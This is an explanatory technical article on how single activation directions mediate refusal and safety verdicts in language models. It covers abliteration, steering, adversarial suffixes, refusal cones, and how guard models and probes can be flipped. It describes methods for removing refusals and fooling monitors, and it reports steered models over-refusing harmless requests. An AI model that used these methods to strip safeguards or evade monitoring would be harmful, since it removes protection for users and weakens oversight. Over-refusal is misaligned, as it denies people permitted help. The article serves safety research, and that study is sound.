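# Single-direction vulnerabilities in safety-relevant model judgments

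## What is a direction in a model's activations, and how can it change a decision?

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The model has a single-direction vulnerability if changing these numbers along one fixed direction can reverse its safety-relevant judgments on many different inputs, so that it answers a request it would have refused or approves a text it would have marked unsafe. The best-known case is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 chat models. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

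Refusal is only one of the judgments at stake, because developers also use language models to check the requests, answers and actions of other language models. If one direction can reverse a model's judgment, a classifier or monitor built on that model may not be trustworthy. Whether it is depends partly on geometry, which requires little more than addition and multiplication, and partly on practical matters such as who can access the model's internals.

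### Activations, directions and two ways to edit them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation there, written x below. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for each token that could come next, so anything the model computes about a request can affect the reply only through these lists.

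An activation x is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a direction r is a vector of length 1 in that space. The projection r·x, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, measures how far x extends along r. A common hypothesis is that models represent many concepts as directions. For example, the projection onto one direction might increase with the harmfulness of a request.

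A simple way to find such a direction is to subtract averages. One runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, takes the mean activation of each set at the same layer and token position, and computes

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

This is the difference-in-means direction. Arditi and colleagues used 128 training requests of each kind, computed a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in a validation set while changing little else. Averaging removes much of what varies within a set, such as topic. But it keeps every average difference between the two sets, so if the harmful requests also happen to be blunter, r will contain some bluntness.

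Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x′ = x + a r

Ablation removes the component of the activation that lies along it:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Steering moves every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes each activation's component along the direction, so it changes some activations a lot and others hardly at all. Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer but ablated at every layer and token position, which keeps later layers from writing the component back. An equivalent edit to the model's weights makes the removal permanent. Each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes W′ = W − r rᵀW. Because r has length 1, rᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix's output has no component along r. This edit is called abliteration when r is the refusal direction. It requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and edit.

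### Guard models, probes and judges

A guard model is a language model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, such as those in Meta's Llama Guard series. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of its text. It can consist of just a vector w and a threshold b, and label activations x "unsafe" whenever w·x > b. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually a general-purpose model following written instructions.

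*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) ran a guard and a judge on the same proposed actions. The guard, Llama Guard 4, returned its standard safe-or-unsafe label, while the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, checked each action against an organization's policy, which among other things ruled out destructive actions without human approval. Judges can also return numbers. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate answers from 0 to 100 for qualities such as coherence. A monitor is a guard model or probe that checks a system's inputs, outputs or actions, and a verdict is the label or score that any of these classifiers returns.

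Four measures describe how well they do:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that a monitor flags.
- Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags.
- AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input gets a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).
- Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack gets what it aims for, usually a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse.

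AUROC does not depend on the threshold an operator chooses, so it can make a monitor look more effective than it is in use. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, on indirectly worded harmful requests. Its AUROC was 0.85, but it flagged only 40% of the requests when its threshold was set for an FPR of 1%.

The last step in all of these classifiers can be a linear readout, regardless of the computation before it. A linear probe is a linear readout by definition. A guard model scores the tokens "safe" and "unsafe", and each score is the dot product of the final activation with a fixed vector, leaving aside a normalization step. The difference between the two scores is therefore also a dot product of that activation with a fixed vector. The same is true for a judge that answers in one word.

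### A worked example

For example, suppose an activation vector x has three entries, the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a classifier returns "unsafe" when r·x exceeds 1. The direction has the required length of 1, since √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.

Let x = (2, 1, 3). Its projection onto r is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2, so the verdict is "unsafe". Ablation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose projection is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the verdict changes to "safe".

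Steering can also flip a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe". The activation (0.5, 0, 3) has a projection of 0.3 and counts as safe. Adding 1.5r = (0.9, 1.2, 0) gives (1.4, 1.2, 3), with a projection of 0.84 + 0.96 = 1.8, and the verdict becomes "unsafe". Any multiple of r above 0.7 would have been enough.

The third entry is the largest in both activations, and neither edit changed it. If the model stored the topic of the request there, the edits would have changed the verdict but not the topic.

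### Why high dimension makes this cheap

In three dimensions, the edit is large, since a step of 1.5 is about half the length of (0.5, 0, 3). With thousands of entries, the same kind of flip takes a much smaller step relative to the activation's length. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is about 4,096, so its length is about 64, but its projection onto any fixed unit vector has a standard deviation of only 1. A shift of three standard deviations along the readout therefore takes a step of length 3, about 5% of the activation's length.

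A random step of length 3 has almost no effect on the same readout. The step is spread over all 4,096 axes, so its component along r is typically 3/64, or about 0.05 standard deviations. A typical random step would need a length of about 192, three times the length of the activation, to move the readout by three standard deviations.

Before large language models, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the same argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why invisible changes to an image can fool an image classifier. Thousands of tiny changes, each with the sign of the matching weight, add up to a large change in the output, whereas zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any weight vector. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that to flip a linear classifier in d dimensions, a step in a random direction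 must be on the order of √d times as long as the best-aimed step. The result carries over to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also showed that the best step within a random subspace of m dimensions must be about √(d/m) times the minimum length, so partial knowledge of the readout helps a good deal. Someone who can search just 1% of the dimensions, or about 41 random directions when d is 4,096, needs a step about ten times the minimum length, compared with 64 times for a single random direction.

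Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what a single layer adds to Llama's residual stream clusters in roughly 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. If 600 dimensions carried all the variance equally and r lay within them, the three-standard-deviation step would be about 12% of the activation's length instead of 5%. A random step of that length within the 600 would move the readout by about 0.12 standard deviations. The contrast is weaker than before, but a small step along r would still move the readout much further than a random one.

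### Why a flipping direction alone proves little

Any classifier, good or poor, that assigns different verdicts to two activations has a direction that can flip its decision, namely the difference between them. The existence of such a direction is therefore not by itself evidence of a flaw. Only a classifier that gave every activation the same verdict would have no such direction, and it would be useless. For a readout that compares w·x with a threshold b, a step of length |w·x − b|/‖w‖ along w reaches the boundary, and any longer step crosses it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives adversarial examples for linear classifiers from the same quantity.

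So the existence of the direction is the wrong thing to look for. Five tests do better at picking out a serious vulnerability.

The same direction should work on many inputs, including ones that weren't used to find it. However, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which difference-in-means vectors pushed behavior the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. The mean shift can hide these reversals, because a strong effect on half the inputs may outweigh a reversed effect on the rest, so the share of verdicts that flip is more informative. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the examples used to compute the vector. Steering succeeds more often when the differences between individual pairs of examples point the same way as their average. The size of the gap between the two classes seems to be a poor predictor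 of steering success, since Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (−0.045) across 50 behaviors.

The step should also be no larger than natural variation. Raw multipliers don't measure this. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the length of the raw difference-in-means vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across models of one family, so the same multiplier meant a different intervention in each. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reports the length of the step as a fraction of the typical activation length, which makes steps comparable between models. But a step can be short by that standard and still extreme along the readout, as in the 5% example, so the spread of real inputs along r matters as well. In Gemma 4 31B, Karne measured a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request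 as harmful, as distinct from whether it refuses. Harmful requests that the model refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9 on this direction, in units of the standard deviation among harmless requests. On that scale, a shift of three is large for a harmless request but ordinary as a distance between the two classes. When steering a guard model, Karne compared the step with the average shift that rewording a request produces.

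A random-direction control tests whether an effect is specific to the chosen direction by repeating the intervention with a random vector of equal length. The random vector should have little effect. Across 109 interventions on four models, Raj found that the chosen directions raised the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average and random ones by 0.001. Random vectors can have larger effects, however. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), a strong push along the chosen direction flipped 78–99% of decisions, while a random push of the same length flipped 10–30%. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that random steering raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 1% and 13%.

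Beating a random vector shows that a direction matters, but not that it is the only one or the right one. This control is weaker evidence than people tend to assume, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the cosine between random directions and one chosen direction in Qwen3-14B and found a standard deviation of 0.014, about what 1/√d gives for 5,000 dimensions. The paper set the step sizes so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. Random directions then produced 26.5% of the chosen direction's effect on average, and directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 with it produced 73%.

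The edit also has to leave the model's other abilities intact. A guard model reduced to noise will miss harmful texts, but that reveals little about how it judges them. Bas and Novak found that as steering grew stronger, the target trait increased and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Whether abilities appear intact also depends on which ones are tested. Raj selected steps that kept losses on three benchmarks within 3 percentage points, and 40 of 55 interventions kept both their effect and those abilities on fresh questions. Yet accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which was not among the three, fell by about 10 points on average, though with only 64 questions, few of the individual drops were clear. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends running the steered model on tasks it gets right without steering, a check that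 suits classifiers well. If performance on those tasks collapses, the vector has probably just forced one label.

Finally, adding and removing the direction should both have the expected effect. If adding r produces the verdict "unsafe" but removing it changes nothing, then r can trigger the verdict, but the model normally relies on something else to reach it. When Luo and colleagues reversed their direction, the effect nearly reversed too, from +4.23 to −3.90. Raj's results for refusal in free-form answers were less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering against refusal lowered the models' refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering toward it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51.

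This two-way test matters most for probes, because a probe can detect a signal in the activations that the model may not use. For example, when Wu and colleagues held one of the neurons most selective for a concept at a fixed value, the output got worse and the concept did not appear. A probe built on such a signal could be accurate on ordinary inputs, but pushing the activations along its direction would flip the probe's classification without changing the model's behavior.

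## What happens when the refusal direction is removed or added?

Refusal is the safety-relevant judgment with the most evidence of a single-direction vulnerability, and most of that evidence builds on the 2024 experiments by Arditi and colleagues. They tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The Qwen and Yi models learned to refuse through fine-tuning and the others through preference optimization, so the result doesn't depend on one type of safety training.

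### Choosing the direction and testing it

The harmful training requests came from three public collections, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The candidate directions came from the template tokens after the user's request, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started generating a response.

Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates with 32 more requests of each kind. Generating full answers for every candidate would have been slow, so they used a shortcut. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability of those tokens at the start of the answer, then

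refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

which is zero when the model is as likely to open with a refusal token as not. The winner was the candidate whose ablation lowered this metric most on harmful requests. It also had to push the metric above zero on harmless requests when added, and its ablation had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. Candidates from the last fifth of the layers were ineligible, because ablation there might only stop the model from producing certain words.

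The main test used 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, none of which had been used to find the direction. One score counted answers containing a stock refusal phrase, and the other counted answers that the guard model Llama Guard 2 labeled safe. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut refusals from 95% to 1% and safe answers from 97% to 15%. Refusals also fell in the other 12 models. The second score is needed because an answer can contain no refusal phrase and still be harmless. For example, one edited model's answer to a request for proof that the Earth is flat began with an offer to help, followed by an explanation that the Earth is round.

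The reverse test used 100 harmless Alpaca requests. Adding the difference-in-means vector at its original layer made the models begin to refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction therefore works on new requests, both when removed and when added, which meets two of the five tests for a serious vulnerability. However, the selection rule already required both effects on the validation requests, and Llama 3 70B only just qualified. Adding the direction brought its refusal metric on harmless requests to only 0.13, which is close to even odds of refusal, compared with 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, which means near-certain refusal.

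The finding is also limited to refusals of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a safety-derived direction left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on other kinds of request, such as incomplete ones.

### Why editing the weights has the same effect

To see why abliteration matches ablation at run time, let x be the activation before some component writes to it, and let t be that component's input. With its original matrix W, the component adds Wt, and ablation then removes everything along r:

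(x + Wt) − r rᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r rᵀx) + (W − r rᵀW)t

If an earlier ablation has removed x's component along r, then rᵀx = 0 and the right-hand side is x + W′t, where W′ is the edited matrix. The edited model produces the same result without intervention. This argument applies first to the embedding matrix, which writes each token's first activation, and then to each later component in turn. The ablated and edited models therefore compute the same activations, so any measurement of one holds for the other.

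The proof assumes that each matrix writes directly into the residual stream. Some models, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, first normalize a component's output and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. The weight edit is incomplete on these models because the edited output is orthogonal to r before this step, but unequal gains change its direction and can make it overlap with r again.

### The system prompt can undo much of the effect

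Arditi and colleagues also ran edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. A classifier decided whether each attack succeeded, and the table gives the success rates. The last column shows results for a much more laborious attack, which optimizes a separate string of text for each request. Except in the third column, the models ran with their default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation.

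| Model | Unedited | Edited, no system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Text optimized per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 79.9% | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 62.9% | 4.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 74.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 74.8% | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 79.2% | 78.0% | not reported |

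After the refusal direction is removed, the system prompt has little effect on how often the attack succeeds on Qwen models, but a very large effect on Llama 2 models. Llama 2's default prompt forbids harmful content at some length, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. This difference in wording doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the attack still succeeded 75.5% of the time on Qwen 7B and 78.0% on Qwen 14B when the edited models received Llama 2's prompt. Across 12 different system prompts, success averaged 30.0% on Llama 2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% on Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama 2 seems to respond more to instructions in general.

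With the right instructions in its system prompt, an edited Llama 2 model still avoids giving most of the harmful answers, so it probably has some other way to decline. This is evidence against the strongest reading of "a single direction", that refusal depends entirely on one direction. But the system prompt gives developers little protection, because anyone who can edit the weights can also leave it out.

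### What the edit leaves intact

On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, most of the edited models scored within the margin of error of the originals. The exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on grade-school mathematics and 2.0 on general knowledge, and Yi 34B, which lost about 1.4 points on each of two tests. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version suggested motives for the lie.

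An edited Llama 3 8B could still write a refusal sentence when a user asked for that exact sentence, so the edit doesn't work by blocking words.

Ablation also did less damage than steering away from refusal by subtracting the difference-in-means vector, though both methods suppressed refusals about equally well. Arditi and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B's loss, or how poorly it predicts a text, on its own answers to harmless requests. The loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation, but to 0.441 under subtraction. Subtraction pushes harmless activations far outside their usual range.

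### Is the change small, and is it specific to this direction?

The added vector has a realistic size because it equals the difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations. Adding it therefore moves an average harmless activation to the harmful mean at the layer of the intervention. Ablation is harder to judge because it sets the projection onto the refusal direction to zero at every layer and token, and zero may not be a typical value for harmless text. The small rise in loss suggests that zero isn't far from typical in these models.

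Arditi and colleagues report no random-direction control for ablation, which is the main gap in their evidence. Later work on other models partly fills it. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed up to ten random directions from Qwen3 8B and 14B without changing their refusal rates. But in Qwen3 1.7B, removing random directions raised attack success from 22% to 45%, so part of the effect of ablation in very small models may be general damage. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested whether refusal directions carry over between languages in Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Ablating them flipped 33–92% of refusals in another language, compared with 0% for random directions.

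### Does safety training create the direction?

Arditi and colleagues also looked at four base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. In these models, harmful requests already produced activations along the refusal direction of the corresponding chat model, and harmless requests did not. The researchers concluded that safety training repurposes a direction that exists in the base model.

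Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMo 3 7B, where most of the chat model's refusal direction appears to be new. A direction computed in the base model from the same contrast between requests had a cosine of only 0.155 with it. Two directions in that space would have a cosine of about 0.012 by chance, so the base model does contain a weak precursor, and the two findings are partly compatible. The base model's activations for the two kinds of request could differ somewhat along the chat model's direction even if they differ most along another. The studies also used different models, and neither shows what is true of models in general.

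### How adversarial suffixes lower the projection

Editing a model requires access to its internals, but a user can sometimes get a similar result with text alone. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Arditi and colleagues tested whether such a suffix acts on the refusal direction. They took a suffix that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B and ran each of 128 harmful requests unchanged, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

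At the last token, activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction, both for the unchanged requests and for those with a random suffix. The adversarial suffix sharply reduced this alignment, to about the level of harmless requests.

They then traced where the drop came from. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and projecting a head's output onto r shows how much it contributes to the refusal direction. In the eight heads that contributed most, the adversarial suffix greatly reduced the output along r. It also shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix, so they copied less information from the text that would have triggered a refusal.

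This suggests that text-based attacks and direct edits can exploit the same weakness. The evidence is thin, because the experiment tested only one suffix on the smallest of the 13 models. The projection fell when refusal did, but the experiment doesn't show that the fall caused the compliance. Arditi and colleagues also note that earlier work found such suffixes leave a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged.

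### Are newer models harder to alter?

All 13 models are now old. The developer of one abliteration method has said that direction-based edits increasingly fail on the latest releases. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim on five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family.

Young edited every model with several methods, including:

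- Difference-in-means, which removes the same kind of direction as the 2024 study.
- A projected variant, which first takes out of that direction whatever it shares with the average harmless activation, and preserves the scale of the weights.
- An optimization-based method, which assumes no direction and fits a change to each weight matrix.

Each method had the same search budget and the same limit on how far it could shift the model's first-token predictions on harmless requests. WildGuard, a guard model that also detects refusals, then labeled the answers to 972 harmful requests not used in the search. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model still refused, with the older release first.

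| Pair | Unedited | Difference-in-means | Projected | Optimization-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
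| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

Newer models were not consistently harder to alter. Averaged over the direction-based methods, the newer release's refusal rate after editing was higher than the older one's by 37 points in the OLMo pair, 17 in the small Qwen pair, 11 in the large Qwen pair and 5 in the Gemma pair, and 1 point lower in the Mistral pair. Only the OLMo increase is clearly distinguishable from noise. When Young repeated the search on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The newer Qwen models also refused more before any edit, which accounts for much of their apparent resistance.

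A single failed edit can make a vulnerable model look robust. Difference-in-means had no effect on Gemma 4, but the optimization-based method reduced its refusals to 0.6%. The results also depended on the source of the test requests. On the four public benchmarks, the direction-based methods left 6.8 points less refusal in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 2. Gemma 4's higher overall refusal after these edits came entirely from a set of malicious-code requests that Young had compiled.

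Olmo 3.1 does seem to resist direction-based edits. Both OLMo models normalize outputs before they reach the residual stream, which makes the weight edit incomplete. But correcting the projected method for this only narrowed the gap between the two models from 61 points to 57. Based on *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), Young suggests that another cause may be training on more varied refusal openings, which can make a model harder to alter by removing one vector. The evidence for this comes from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and nobody has checked whether it explains the larger model's resistance.

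A high number in the table shows that a model resisted a fixed amount of effort, not that it is safe. Altered versions of Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3.8 published by others refused only 0.7% and 1.4% of the same requests, and their average scores on capability tests were within a point of the originals. The evidence for the single-direction account is also stronger than the difference-in-means column suggests. The projected variant still removes just one direction from each matrix it edits, and it lowered the refusal rate of Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, from 89.9% to 14.0%. In that case, the older method had picked a poor direction or removed it badly.

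Other results are less favorable to a single direction. Winninger removed one difference-in-means direction from four Qwen3 models and measured attack success of 80% at 1.7 billion parameters, 51% at 4 billion, 7% at 8 billion and 6% at 14 billion. Attack success on the older Qwen2.5 7B was 65%. Removing several directions worked better on the 8-billion model. The 7% is hard to reconcile with the many refusals that *Recoverable but Unused* flipped in the same model. Part of the difference may be that Winninger counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained harmful information, a stricter standard than the absence of a refusal. Winninger also let the models reason at length before answering, whereas Young switched reasoning off.

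*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) tried abliteration on 24 open-weight models and sorted them into three tiers of susceptibility. It found that the type of safety training and the architecture most reliably predicted susceptibility. Model size alone doesn't predict it across families.

Young's data also suggest that refusal rates are less reliable for edited models when they are measured by matching stock phrases, as the 2024 study did for one of its two scores. Phrase matching agreed well with WildGuard on unedited models (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreement fell to 0.40 on edited models in the four larger pairs. Edited models often add disclaimers to answers that otherwise comply, and phrase matching counts these answers as refusals. Answers that avoid refusing are also not always harmful. In the same four pairs, a separate classifier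 judged 75% of them harmful.

### The same result in diffusion language models

All the models so far write from left to right, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A masked diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills it in over many denoising steps, and every token can draw on every other. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) repeated the ablation experiment on three such models, again using 128 training requests of each kind and testing on the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

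In LLaDA-8B, ablation cut refusals from 97% to 0% and safe answers from 99% to 16%. In LLaDA-1.5, refusals fell from 98% to 7% and safe answers from 100% to 19%. The results for the third model, MMaDA, are weaker evidence because it refused only 26% of the requests before ablation. A competing prompt-based attack also removed every refusal phrase from LLaDA-8B's answers, but 57% of those answers were still safe, so ablation did more than suppress the wording of refusals.

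In the LLaDA diffusion models, a direction computed from template tokens before the user's request worked almost as well as one computed from the tokens after it. This couldn't happen in a left-to-right model, where those earlier tokens contain no information about what follows. Ablating the direction only during the first denoising steps had most of the effect, and ablating it only during the last few had little, which suggests that refusal is determined early. These experiments only removed the direction, so they don't establish whether adding it would make a diffusion model refuse harmless requests.

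The direction also carried over between languages. Removing a direction computed from English requests cut LLaDA-8B's refusals of Chinese requests from 97% to 1%, and removing one computed from Chinese requests left only 3% of English requests refused. But when Shnaidman and colleagues ablated LLaDA-8B's direction in Llama 3 8B, nothing measurable changed. They take this to mean that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture. A simpler explanation is that separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, so a vector from one is more or less arbitrary in the other, even if both represent refusal in the same way. If so, the failed transfer is also an unplanned random-direction control for Llama 3 8B, one of the 13 original models, in which removing an arbitrary direction from every layer left the model's refusals in place.

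## Is refusal carried by one direction or several?

Removing one direction can stop a chat model from refusing, but other directions may matter too. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that removing several related directions from Qwen2 7B raised attack success from 78% to 96%. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, went further and rejected the single-direction account. Part of the disagreement is about what "carried by" means, because many directions can influence a behavior even if removing one is enough to switch it off.

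### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They started with a random vector and adjusted it so that adding more of it would make refusal more likely, and ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They ran this search on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

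A single direction found this way switches refusal off about as well as the difference-in-means direction. On JailbreakBench, ablating the difference-in-means direction gave attack success rates of 53–80%, depending on the model, and the optimized direction came within 2.3 points of that in every model. It also did less damage to other abilities, and the loss on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average. But the main advantage of the search is finding directions that averaging would never produce, such as ones perpendicular to the difference in means.

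The researchers then looked for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from N unit vectors b₁, …, b_N that are all perpendicular to each other. It contains every direction that combines them without a negative coefficient:

cone = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero}

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. It is a refusal cone only if every direction in it meets both conditions, not just the vectors at its edges.

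The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. To test them, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. The worst directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. The drop was smaller in Qwen2.5 14B than in the 1.5B version, perhaps because its residual stream, with 5,120 numbers instead of 1,536, has room for more distinct directions. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit.

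A cone is only limited evidence for separate mechanisms, because it can also arise when several directions overlap with a single readout. Suppose a model refuses whenever b₁·x + b₂·x exceeds 3, and a harmful request has a projection of 2 onto each vector. The sum is 4, so the model refuses. Ablating either b₁ or b₂ lowers the sum to 2, and ablating the direction halfway between them lowers it to 0. Ablating any other direction in the cone also switches refusal off. Ablating (b₁ − b₂)/√2, which is outside the cone because it needs a negative coefficient, has no effect. Yet this model has only one readout, along b₁ + b₂.

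### Directions that don't affect each other

To show that there is more than one mechanism, one needs directions that work separately. Being perpendicular isn't enough. If r and v are perpendicular, then ablating v at one layer leaves the projection onto r unchanged:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

But the later layers compute their outputs from the edited activation, so they may write less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B, where they found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

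They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer in a normal run, and let x̃ be the activation at the same layer when v is ablated throughout. Then r and v are representationally independent if

cos(x, r) = cos(x̃, r)

at every layer considered, and the same holds with r and v swapped. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other, even after all the computation in between.

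The researchers added this requirement to their search and looked for directions one by one, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those already found. They found several, though attack success fell as the search went on. It stayed well above that of random vectors. The first independent direction had a success rate of about 36%, compared with 53–80% for difference-in-means. The decline may mean that models have few independent refusal mechanisms, or only that the search gets harder with every added constraint. Adversarial text could also suppress the first independent direction, so suppressing it doesn't require direct edits.

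Ablating several independent directions in Gemma 2 2B worked better than ablating one, which is the best evidence that they act through different mechanisms. But it took four to beat the single difference-in-means direction, and adding more helped little. The search trained every direction on the same target answers, which may have kept it from finding more distinct mechanisms.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that the usual refusal direction, which is an average, combines many signals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a range of jailbreaks and measured how its activations shifted. One dominant direction of change predicted refusal well in later layers, but so did some smaller ones perpendicular to it. These had almost no overlap with the usual refusal direction.

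Some of the smaller directions respond to features of a request such as role-play or fictional framing. In one handwritten example, the dominant direction at layer 14 contributed +0.517 to the dominant direction at layer 25, while a direction for fictional framing contributed −0.108. Fictional framing seems to weaken the main refusal signal slightly, but one example can't show how general this effect is.

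### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues asked whether models use the same direction to refuse different kinds of request. Their 11 categories include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform, questions that treat it as a person, and harmless requests that look dangerous. For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 requests of each kind in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

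The directions for different categories differed a lot. In Gemma, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete questions and harmless requests that look dangerous, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The safety categories formed one cluster, and the incomplete or impossible requests formed another.

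Yet steering along these directions had similar effects. Joad and colleagues tested each one on 200 requests, half of which called for a refusal and half of which were harmless. In their main comparison, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each half. This agreement doesn't mean much, since any strong push toward refusal would produce rates near 100%.

The results at lower strengths are more informative. At one intermediate strength, over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%, so some directions clearly have a stronger effect than others. But the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal was nearly the same across directions. Five of them reached an over-refusal rate of 65–69% at some strength, where their refusal rates were all 95–100%. One clear exception was in Qwen 7B, where steering along the direction for incomplete questions had almost no effect.

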